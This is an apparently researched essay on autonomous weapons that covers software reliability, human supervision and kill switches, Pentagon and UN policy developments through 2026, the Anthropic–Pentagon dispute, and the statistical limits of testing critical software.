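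The space shuttle is stronger evidence for the defenders, because its software controlled a dangerous machine and could not be stopped for repairs during a launch. The Eastport Study Group acknowledged that software errors had delayed launches, but wrote that the shuttle had never encountered an error in its critical code for ascent and descent. The main flight program had roughly half a million lines. A large permanent team reviewed every change and traced each error to the step that had failed to catch it. The team became known for releasing versions with very few errors as a result, but this process cost far more than ordinary software development.

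The shuttle therefore counts against any claim that large programs must be full of dangerous mistakes. But NASA knew the laws of flight in advance, kept the program's task fairly stable and flew it many times, with no enemy disguising the runway or jamming the sensors. The shuttle's record also did not show that other software was equally good. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) warned against assuming that software was already dependable enough, or that it would improve without special effort.

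### Comparing weapons with people

The modern case for autonomous weapons begins with the failings of soldiers. Ronald Arkin, whose "ethical governor" Fleischman attacked, argues that a robot need not follow the laws of war perfectly, only better than people do. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it has identified a target, even if that means the enemy destroys it. It also does not panic or take revenge. As evidence of soldiers' misconduct, Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. He does not claim that robots can meet his standard yet, and has supported a moratorium on using them until they do.

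In *The Case for Killer Robots*, an engineer's defence of lethal AI, Marks (2020) contrasts the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, which killed more than 20,000 people, with precise missiles that can spare most of those living near a target. He accepts that programmers will fail to imagine some situations and that "accidents happen", and wants people to supervise the weapons where possible. Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril, made a similar comparison in 2025, when he said he saw no moral merit in preferring a land mine, which cannot tell a school bus from a tank, to a weapon that can.

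The result depends on what the weapon is compared with. An autonomous drone may be better than a mine and still worse than a careful drone pilot. Arkin's survey doesn't settle the matter, because a robot that never takes revenge may still mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle more often than a soldier would. A fair test would measure the harm from both revenge and mistaken identity, for soldiers and machines on the same mission.

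It would also have to count the attacks. Suppose soldiers strike the wrong target in 2 attacks out of 100 and a drone does so in 1 out of 100. Replacing 1,000 attacks by soldiers with 1,000 by drones would reduce the wrong strikes from 20 to 10. But if the army makes 3,000 attacks because drones are cheap and safe for it to use, the wrong strikes rise to 30, and more innocent people are hit even though the drone is more accurate than the soldiers.

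*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 article in the military ethics journal Ethik und Militär, presents the most careful version of the argument. It asks whether a particular user can rely on a weapon for a particular task in a particular place, and rejects the question of whether a weapon is reliable in general. A rifle that never jams in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, and a marine who regularly cleans it will have less trouble than a novice. The article compares people using autonomous weapons with people using conventional ones, because an autonomous weapon also depends on crews who maintain it, know its limits and choose where to send it.

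### From the test range to the battlefield

The main objection is that an error rate measured in a laboratory is a poor guide to the error rate in war. This can be true even if the software works equally well in both places. A drone might recognise 99 per cent of tanks and mistake 1 per cent of other vehicles for tanks. On a test range with 500 tanks and 500 lorries, it would attack 495 tanks and 5 lorries, so 1 per cent of its attacks would be wrong. In a town with 10 tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, it would attack about 10 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, so half of its attacks would be wrong.

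The software will probably also perform worse in practice. Marks describes a program that seemed to tell wolves from dogs but was really detecting snow in the background. He explains that such software works only while new cases resemble the ones it learned from, and that an enemy will try to make them different. Protesters in Hong Kong shone lasers into cameras to defeat facial recognition, and modern tanks can change their appearance.

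Defenders can reply that no sensible commander would send that drone into the town. If it hunted through an armoured formation with 990 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, only about one attack in 10,000 would be wrong. To bring wrong attacks in the town down to 1 per cent, engineers would have to make the software about 100 times less likely to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. Choosing the setting well can therefore achieve more than years of work on the software. The 2024 article gives the example of a drone that clears an enemy trench within a limited area and time. It also discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source they detect. If a commander fires such a missile where civilian transmitters are operating and it destroys one, the article argues that the commander is to blame, because anyone familiar with the missile would have predicted that result.

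This reply works when people know the setting well. A marine can see sand and notices at once when his rifle jams, but a commander may not know that a civilian transmitter is behind the next hill, and a drone that has hit the wrong vehicle may report a success. Even a trench holds people protected by the laws of war, such as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The article compares the drone with artillery, which cannot spare them either. The drone may be acceptable by that comparison, but an infantry platoon could have taken prisoners.

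## The case that a supervising human makes imperfect software acceptable

Some military analysts accept that weapons software will fail, but argue that armed forces can still use it if a person can limit the harm. Scharre, who had earlier led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, set out this view at length in his 2016 study. For the sake of argument, he assumed that such weapons could do their job lawfully in most conditions, and focused on what happens when they fail.

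Better testing makes those occasions rarer but cannot end them, because a small risk adds up over many uses. Suppose tests show that an air-defence weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft each time it encounters one. A major campaign can involve millions of encounters, and two million would lead to about 200 such attacks. Strict safety routines also help. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre thought it effectively impossible to apply the same rigour to every autonomous weapon in many countries. He therefore wanted a fail-safe to limit the harm once a weapon has failed, preferably a person who approves each attack.

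### The three roles and the Kosovo church

A person can do three different jobs when a weapon attacks, according to Scharre:

- As the essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target, such as steering it.
- As the moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether a target is worth the likely harm to people nearby.
- As the fail-safe, the person changes or stops the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation turns out to be different.

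His example comes from NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E aircraft went to attack a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a guided weapon that an officer in the aircraft steers remotely using the picture from an infrared camera in its nose. The crew aimed it at coordinates from their operations centre and could not yet see the radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and they saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer said he was ditching the weapon and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. The recording later showed an Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

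The crew performed all three roles in those few seconds. The officer saved the church because he recognised something nobody had told him to look for. The weapon was working properly and flying where its crew had sent it, so a proof that its software was correct would not have saved the church.

But the conditions were unusually good. The crew had only one weapon to watch, a working video link and an empty field within reach, and they were already watching the screen because they had to steer. Modern weapons can steer themselves, which removes the first role and a strong reason to pay attention. Scharre thought people could still perform the other two. The crew of a satellite-guided bomb could call off the attack if they had a view of the target just before impact, a link to the bomb and enough time. The Kosovo case shows that such a rescue is possible, but one success can't show how often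 crews would manage it.

### Many copies of the same mistake

Thousands of weapons may run the same program and share its flaws. Scharre warned that large numbers of them could fail at once and attack their own side. People's mistakes vary more, and one operator may misread a display that a colleague reads correctly.

This matters even if people and machines make the same number of mistakes on average. Suppose 100 soldiers each see a vehicle of an unfamiliar type, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking it for an enemy tank. On average, one soldier gets it wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that more than five get it wrong is about 1 in 2,000. Now suppose the soldiers are replaced by 100 drones whose shared software misidentifies one unfamiliar type in every 100. The average is still one mistake per type, but all 100 drones misidentify that one type and none misidentifies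 the other 99.

A person who must approve each attack can stop the software from repeating a mistake many times. Scharre compared this person to the "circuit breakers" that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices fall too fast. His example was C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. Its radars find and track the incoming rounds, and its software creates no-fire zones around friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

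The benefit of human supervision depends on the operators having some information independent of the software's classification. If 100 operators see only the word "tank" on their screens, they may all approve the same wrong attack. A camera picture of the vehicle gives each of them a chance to spot the error.

### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from 2023, requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force, but it does not require a person to approve every attack. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, who had written with Scharre on human control and headed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and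 told reporters that it prohibited no particular weapon. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, read the new text as an attempt to make such weapons easier to field.

Several of its rules concern stopping a weapon or limiting its failures:

- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".
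- Trained operators must have "clear procedures" for switching the system's functions on and off.
- Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which means reducing those of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

The rule on time and area relies on the weapon to stop itself, so it works only if the weapon can detect that it has exceeded its limits. The rule on procedures does not specify how quickly a weapon must shut down or whether operators must be able to reach it after launch.

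Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in an emergency. The directive gives the armed forces a reason to keep a supervisor, because supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects do not need this approval. The 2023 edition omits the 2012 rule about lost communications, but a weapon meant to choose new targets after losing its link would still count as autonomous and would normally need approval.

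None of these rules contains a number, such as a maximum rate of unintended engagements, a time within which a stop must take effect or a required success rate for stop orders. One under secretary must oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so the Pentagon may set figures elsewhere. Without a figure, much depends on who estimates the risk. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000.

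The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the defence secretary adopted in February 2020, are more explicit about stopping. The "governable" principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", and the 2023 directive applies it to weapons that use AI. The principle covers weapons already in use, but it sets no time limit and does not specify whether a person or the software disengages the weapon. It also leaves out cases like the one in Kosovo, where the weapon showed no unintended behaviour before the officer intervened.

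In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have since endorsed. It calls on governments to adopt safeguards against failures, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no measurable standard.

### Changes in 2026

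On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to issue an update and required him to review it every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, but news coverage up to early December mentions no new edition. The 2023 text appears to still be in force, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without announcing it.

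The memorandum keeps the idea that people must be able to intervene. All AI for national security must be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor the system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". As before, there is no deadline or required success rate for intervening. The memorandum also restricts who may hold a kill switch by requiring the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable AI on which its forces depend. The Pentagon had clashed with the AI company Anthropic over a related question. Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

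A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) feared that weaker reviews would lead to attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident to get the host country to expel American forces from its bases. He asked how the new directive would prevent this.

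Other plans suggest that the Pentagon wants more autonomy. The April 2026 targeting manual states that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by October 2027.

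The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, found that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidelines on AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). It surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way, including some that identify targets. Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, as a 2021 memo recommends. Only three of the 10 authorised posts in the office that teaches staff about the guidelines were filled. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and long-term monitoring is different from watching a single attack. But a policy of corrective action depends on somebody collecting evidence that a system has gone wrong.

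British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report from around early June. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are debating similar changes. Supporters of such changes can point to Ukraine, where drones increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

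Even if the requirement were dropped, a person could still watch a drone choose a target and call it off. But jamming, which creates the strongest military case for letting drones choose targets, also cuts off supervisors, leaving them least able to stop a bad choice.

### Supervision in name only

Critics object that a person may be formally in charge without controlling anything. An operator who sees the software make hundreds of correct choices will be tempted to approve the next one without checking it. Scharre acknowledged this danger. He wrote that too much trust in automation would produce a human in the loop "in name only", and he blamed such trust for the accidental Patriot shootdowns of 2003. He proposed training operators to use their own judgment and building a military culture that holds them responsible for it.

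Training cannot give operators more time, however. If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each proposal. The crew over Kosovo needed about nine seconds to act after their view of a single target became clearer. An army can avoid the problem by giving each operator fewer drones, but then the drones save less labour.

Supporters reply that supervision during the attack is only part of human control. Scharre divided control into predicting how a weapon will behave where it is used and correcting it when it misbehaves. A commander can do much of the predicting before launch by limiting the time, the area and the kind of target. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h and its camera covers a strip 500 metres wide. It can search 100 square kilometres in two hours, but only about eight in ten minutes. If every 10 square kilometres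 contains one civilian vehicle that the software could mistake for a target, the longer flight will pass about ten of them and the shorter flight about one.

The commander can also decide beforehand what the weapon may do if it loses contact. Scharre described three settings for unmanned vehicles. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets a person has already approved, and protects itself without lethal force. A "fail-dangerous" one may also shoot back in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets without approval. He was not convinced that armed forces needed the last setting for offensive missions, and argued that nearby crews with short-range, jam-resistant radios could often approve attacks instead.

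Limits on a weapon do not replace a person who can see the target, because people set those limits using the same information they used to choose the target, and that information may be wrong. In Kosovo, a tight limit around the coordinates would have kept the weapon on course for the church.

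## The case for banning weapons whose behaviour cannot be predicted

The laws of war require people who plan an attack to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. They can do this only if they can predict what their weapon will do. The ICRC warns that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes these rules hard to follow. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, and its proposal makes no exception for those with a kill switch.

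### Why a stop order does not replace a forecast

A stop order lowers the risk of a wrong attack, but it does not help a commander estimate that risk. The weapon described earlier malfunctions on one mission in 1,000, and its operators can stop it 95 per cent of the time. That leaves a known risk of about 1 in 20,000, and a commander can decide whether the target justifies it. If nobody knows whether the weapon malfunctions on one mission in 1,000 or one in 10, the remaining risk with the same switch is somewhere between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 200. The switch still makes the risk 20 times smaller, but the highest estimate is 100 times the lowest, just as it was without the switch.

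A good enough switch could make even the highest estimate acceptable, but the 95 per cent figure is doubtful for a weapon whose behaviour cannot be predicted. Operators notice a malfunction by comparing what the weapon does with what they expect. If they have no firm expectation, they can't tell whether a sudden turn is a clever approach to a real target or the start of a mistaken attack.

A weapon can be predictable even if nobody knows every detail of what it will do. Gunners cannot say where a single shell will land, but they know how widely shells scatter at a given range, so they can aim to keep a hospital outside that area. Suppose a navy sends an autonomous weapon to hunt radars in open sea where the only ships are enemy warships. Its users don't know which ship it will strike first, but they know it will be a warship. The same weapon would be unpredictable off a busy harbour, where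 it might strike a civilian ship instead.

The argument therefore counts more against radio orders than against built-in limits. A commander sets a timer or boundary before launch, so they can include it in the forecast, provided the mechanism works. A radio order helps only if someone notices later that the forecast was wrong.

### What the Red Cross and the campaigners want

The ICRC proposes two prohibitions. The first would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, a test the ICRC has used since 2021. A weapon could fail this test because of its design, for example if it keeps learning during a mission, or because of where an army uses it. The second would cover autonomous weapons that target people directly. The ICRC (2026) repeated this demand in a working paper for the final session of the UN expert group, which began on 31 August. It also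 asked states to restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature".

Restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature would exclude many targets whose legal status can change while the weapon is on its way. A tank is a military objective by nature and will still be one an hour after launch. A school becomes one only through its use, for instance when soldiers move in, and stops being one when they leave. An autonomous weapon launched while soldiers are in the school might arrive after they have left.

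Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended limits on the duration, area and scale of these weapons' use, and on their use where civilians are present. It wants people to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. Under this proposal, a kill switch is an extra condition for weapons that are already predictable.

The ban on targeting people rests partly on the same concern about prediction. A legal adviser to the ICRC says in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that machines may not recognise the signals that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. A soldier can become protected within seconds by dropping a rifle, and a supervisor would have to see this and stop the weapon before it fired.

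Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition also want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates others, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The coalition would ban weapons that target people and weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Its control test could give different results from the ICRC's prediction test. The radar-hunting weapon over the open sea would be predictable even if nobody could recall it, but a strict reading of "meaningful control" might rule it out. A good kill switch could help a weapon pass the coalition's test, but it would not make the weapon's effects easier to foresee.

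### The moral objection

Many supporters of a ban also believe it is wrong for a machine to kill a person, however well the machine works. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called this "crossing a moral red line". This objection would apply even if the kill switch were perfect.

The technical objection to autonomous weapons, that their behaviour cannot be predicted, is separate from the moral objection to machines killing people. A gun could fire at anyone who enters a fenced strip where only enemy soldiers ever go. If its makers have tested it thoroughly and a guard can stop it instantly, the technical objection is weak, but the moral one is as strong as before. An unpredictable drone that attacks unmanned radar stations could sometimes mistake a civilian weather radar for one. If nobody is nearby, the drone kills no one, but its users still cannot foresee what it will destroy.

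Autonomous weapons can be dangerous even when they work as intended. An NPR report carried by WGCU describes a swarm of drones that someone could program to kill everyone carrying a poster. Such a swarm might be entirely predictable, and its owners might have a perfect kill switch but not want to use it.

Better software could therefore weaken the case against unpredictable weapons without weakening the moral case. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people relies on both arguments, so it would still have some support even if machines could recognise a surrender.

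### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, objects to autonomous weapons on the narrower ground that AI models are not reliable enough to be used in them safely, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* describes this as a claim about today's models, so better models could remove the objection. Anthropic's refusal also covers only its own products.

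Anthropic has accepted other military work. In a court petition summarised by The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to lift all its restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's refusal should not count as support for a ban, because refusing to supply a product for now is different from asking states to outlaw a weapon.

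The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to constrain military action. Government lawyers added that the restrictions could create uncertainty about how the Pentagon may use Claude. They also said the restrictions might disable military systems during operations, which would in effect give the supplier a kill switch.

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California blocked one, calling it "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held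 that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the judges did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for weapons.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still not ruled on the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably grant it.

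### What the expert group agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, its expert group met formally for 30 days to work on the "elements" of a possible instrument, without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The group adopted the elements on 4 September 2026.

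The chair summarised the resulting elements a week later, according to an automatic United Nations transcript of the meeting. They describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that existing humanitarian law applies, and include related prohibitions. They also require control and human judgment, specify how people should exercise them, and include measures to reduce risks and hold people accountable.

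An earlier draft from the GGE on LAWS, dated December 2025, banned the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The clause on deactivation and self-destruction came later, in a list of measures that states "should" take. On a natural reading, a weapon with unforeseeable effects was banned even if its users could switch it off. By 1 September 2026 the list included the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The organisation urged states to keep that ability in the text, and a rule that only a person may change a weapon's targets and mission.

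In another late change, on 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph on the manufacture of these weapons, among other things, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The December version had told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

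According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record on the last day that it did not read the text as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. This is one state's interpretation, but it shows how loosely a government could apply the requirement of human control.

The chair's summary mentions neither deactivation nor self-destruction. Austria complained that "important paragraphs" had disappeared, so the drafts are weak evidence of what the final text requires on either point. The UN's disarmament office lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026).

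### The review conference of November 2026

By August, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which, according to the ICRC, 163 states called for negotiations. But the CCW's consensus rule lets a single state block a decision.

The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Human Rights Watch and its allies wanted states to negotiate a binding protocol within one year. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations, and around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, according to Khaama Press. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The United States had suggested spending five years drafting non-binding guidelines.

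The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate for two years of work. States agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. An expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", Anews reported. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

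### The opponents' case and the replies

Russia argued at the September preparatory meeting that existing humanitarian law applies in full to weapons that use AI. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. The delegate agreed that human control was important, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

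Supporters of a treaty agree that the law applies but say it is too general. Austria warned at the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". States have added specific rules to general ones before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, even though the law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering.

Russia's argument is strongest against the ban on unpredictable weapons, because the December draft prohibited only what humanitarian law already requires states to avoid. A ban on targeting people would go further than existing law, which allows attacks on enemy soldiers, and so would a firm limit on the kinds of target.

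Opponents can also point to unsettled definitions. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) lists the meaning of the term and human control among the main disagreements. The expert group has since adopted a working description based on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair explained that if people pick out a particular enemy formation, it counts as a specific group of targets. If they name only a class of targets and the weapon chooses among them, the weapon falls under the description.

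The description could include air-defence systems that armies have used for decades. That would not make them illegal, because the proposed instrument would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The word "predictable" is a bigger problem, because neither the ICRC's proposal nor the December draft specifies how often a weapon may surprise its users before the ban applies. A government could therefore declare almost any weapon predictable enough.

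The remaining objection is that rivals may not comply with a ban. In the week before the conference, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, warned in a speech against "quoting laws to men with swords". Cheating would also be hard to detect, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other.

Campaigners often cite the landmine ban, which countries negotiated outside the UN process after talks there stalled. The United States never ratified it, but over time stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpile. Opponents of a new ban can point out that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

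Fear of falling behind rivals is a weaker argument against banning unpredictable weapons than against banning predictable ones. An army that gave up accurate, predictable drones might lose battles to an enemy that kept them. It would lose much less by giving up weapons whose effects it could not foresee, because these might also attack its own troops.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would need a way to show which weapons are predictable. The December draft asked each state to review and test its own weapons, including through realistic simulations, and made sharing review practices voluntary. It also asked states to ensure that the people in charge understood a weapon's likely effects. The chair found this hard to guarantee, and the adopted text requires only that the effects "can be understood". A government could try to meet that standard with simulations, but these tend to leave out whatever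 the designers overlooked, as Smith warned in 1985.

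## How much testing and mathematical proof can establish

A commander mainly needs to know how often a weapon will do something dangerous. Critics of weapons software start from the premise that nobody can show a large program to be free of errors. They are right about most programs, but a program can contain many errors and hardly ever fail. Testing can show whether failures are rare enough when the acceptable rate is modest, but not when it is extremely low. Mathematical proof can go further, but so far only for fairly small programs whose task someone can state exactly.

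### Errors per thousand lines

Programmers often measure code quality in faults per thousand lines. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), 27 students each wrote a program of between 327 and 1,004 lines. Each program passed 200 tests, but further testing revealed 45 faults across them, or between 1.7 and 5.1 per thousand lines. Even at the lower rate, 10 million lines of missile-defence software would contain about 17,000 faults. Student programs are only a rough guide, however. The space shuttle's programmers did far better at far greater cost, while very large systems also have faults in the connections between their parts, which short programs do not have.

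These counts are a poor measure of danger. In one of the students' programs, a function sometimes returned whatever value was in the computer's memory, but this caused only 607 failures in a million tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

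Faults this rare still matter to an army that runs many copies of the same program. A fleet of 10,000 drones that each fly for an hour a day accumulates about 417 years of running time every year. If the software contained 100 such faults, the fleet would run into one about eight times a year.

### What a run of successful tests shows

Suppose a weapon has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and one trial does not affect another. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long run of successes is unlikely if p is large, so testers can rule out any value of p that gives the run a chance below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 faultless flights, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the weapon fails on no more than 1 flight in 100. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes 30,000 faultless flights. A single failure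 raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

An army could afford to fly a cheap drone 3,000 times, which would be enough to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if no flight failed. Testing cannot practically establish the standard usually quoted for critical systems on airliners, which is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this standard is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years. Showing that a system meets it would take three billion faultless hours, or about 340,000 years. With 1,000 copies running side by side, the test would still take 340 years.

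Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a program that is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be about 114 years.

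Engineers have looked for ways round this limit. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as they fix errors, then extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner standard after 23 repairs. But by then errors would be so rare that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

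Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the records of a command and control system. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, the total time on test grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less.

A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. This is a problem for drone makers, who update their software often to keep up with the enemy. If a maker releases a new version every month and has time for only 3,000 test flights before each release, those flights alone cannot show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

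Another option is to rely on the developer's record, as NASA did when it based new spacecraft programs on old ones. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, for someone who starts with no opinion, n successes in n projects give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product misses its target. Even this figure assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

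For the same observer, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without a failure. Anyone who claims much higher reliability after a short test must have been confident before the test began, and has to justify that confidence in some other way.

Regulators have adapted to these limits. British guidelines for nuclear power stations assumed that safety software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed, however good it appeared to be. The civil aviation guidance of the time called for good practice and documentation rather than a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this provided far less assurance than such a system needs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes other guidance that also does not rely on formulas to predict software reliability.

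All these figures are valid only if the trials resemble actual use, and an enemy works to make actual use different. If a combination of signals would occur by chance on one flight in a million, an enemy who discovers it and learns to transmit it can make it occur on every flight.

### Why backup programs fail together

If one program cannot be reliable enough, engineers might get a more reliable result by having separate teams write versions of it, running them all at once and letting the majority decide. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million. A weapon's designers could defend a software kill switch in the same way, on the grounds that the main program and the switch would both have to fail before anyone came to harm.

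Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. They used a small part of a missile-defence system, a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Twenty-seven of their students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared its 241 yes-or-no results for each case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. They counted any difference as a failure, even if it did not change the launch decision.

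Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once in two cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and programs from different universities shared some of them. For example, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of the points was zero. They forgot that the angle is 180 degrees when that point lies between the other two. Knight and Leveson suspected that people find the same parts of a problem hard. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had already used and corrected.

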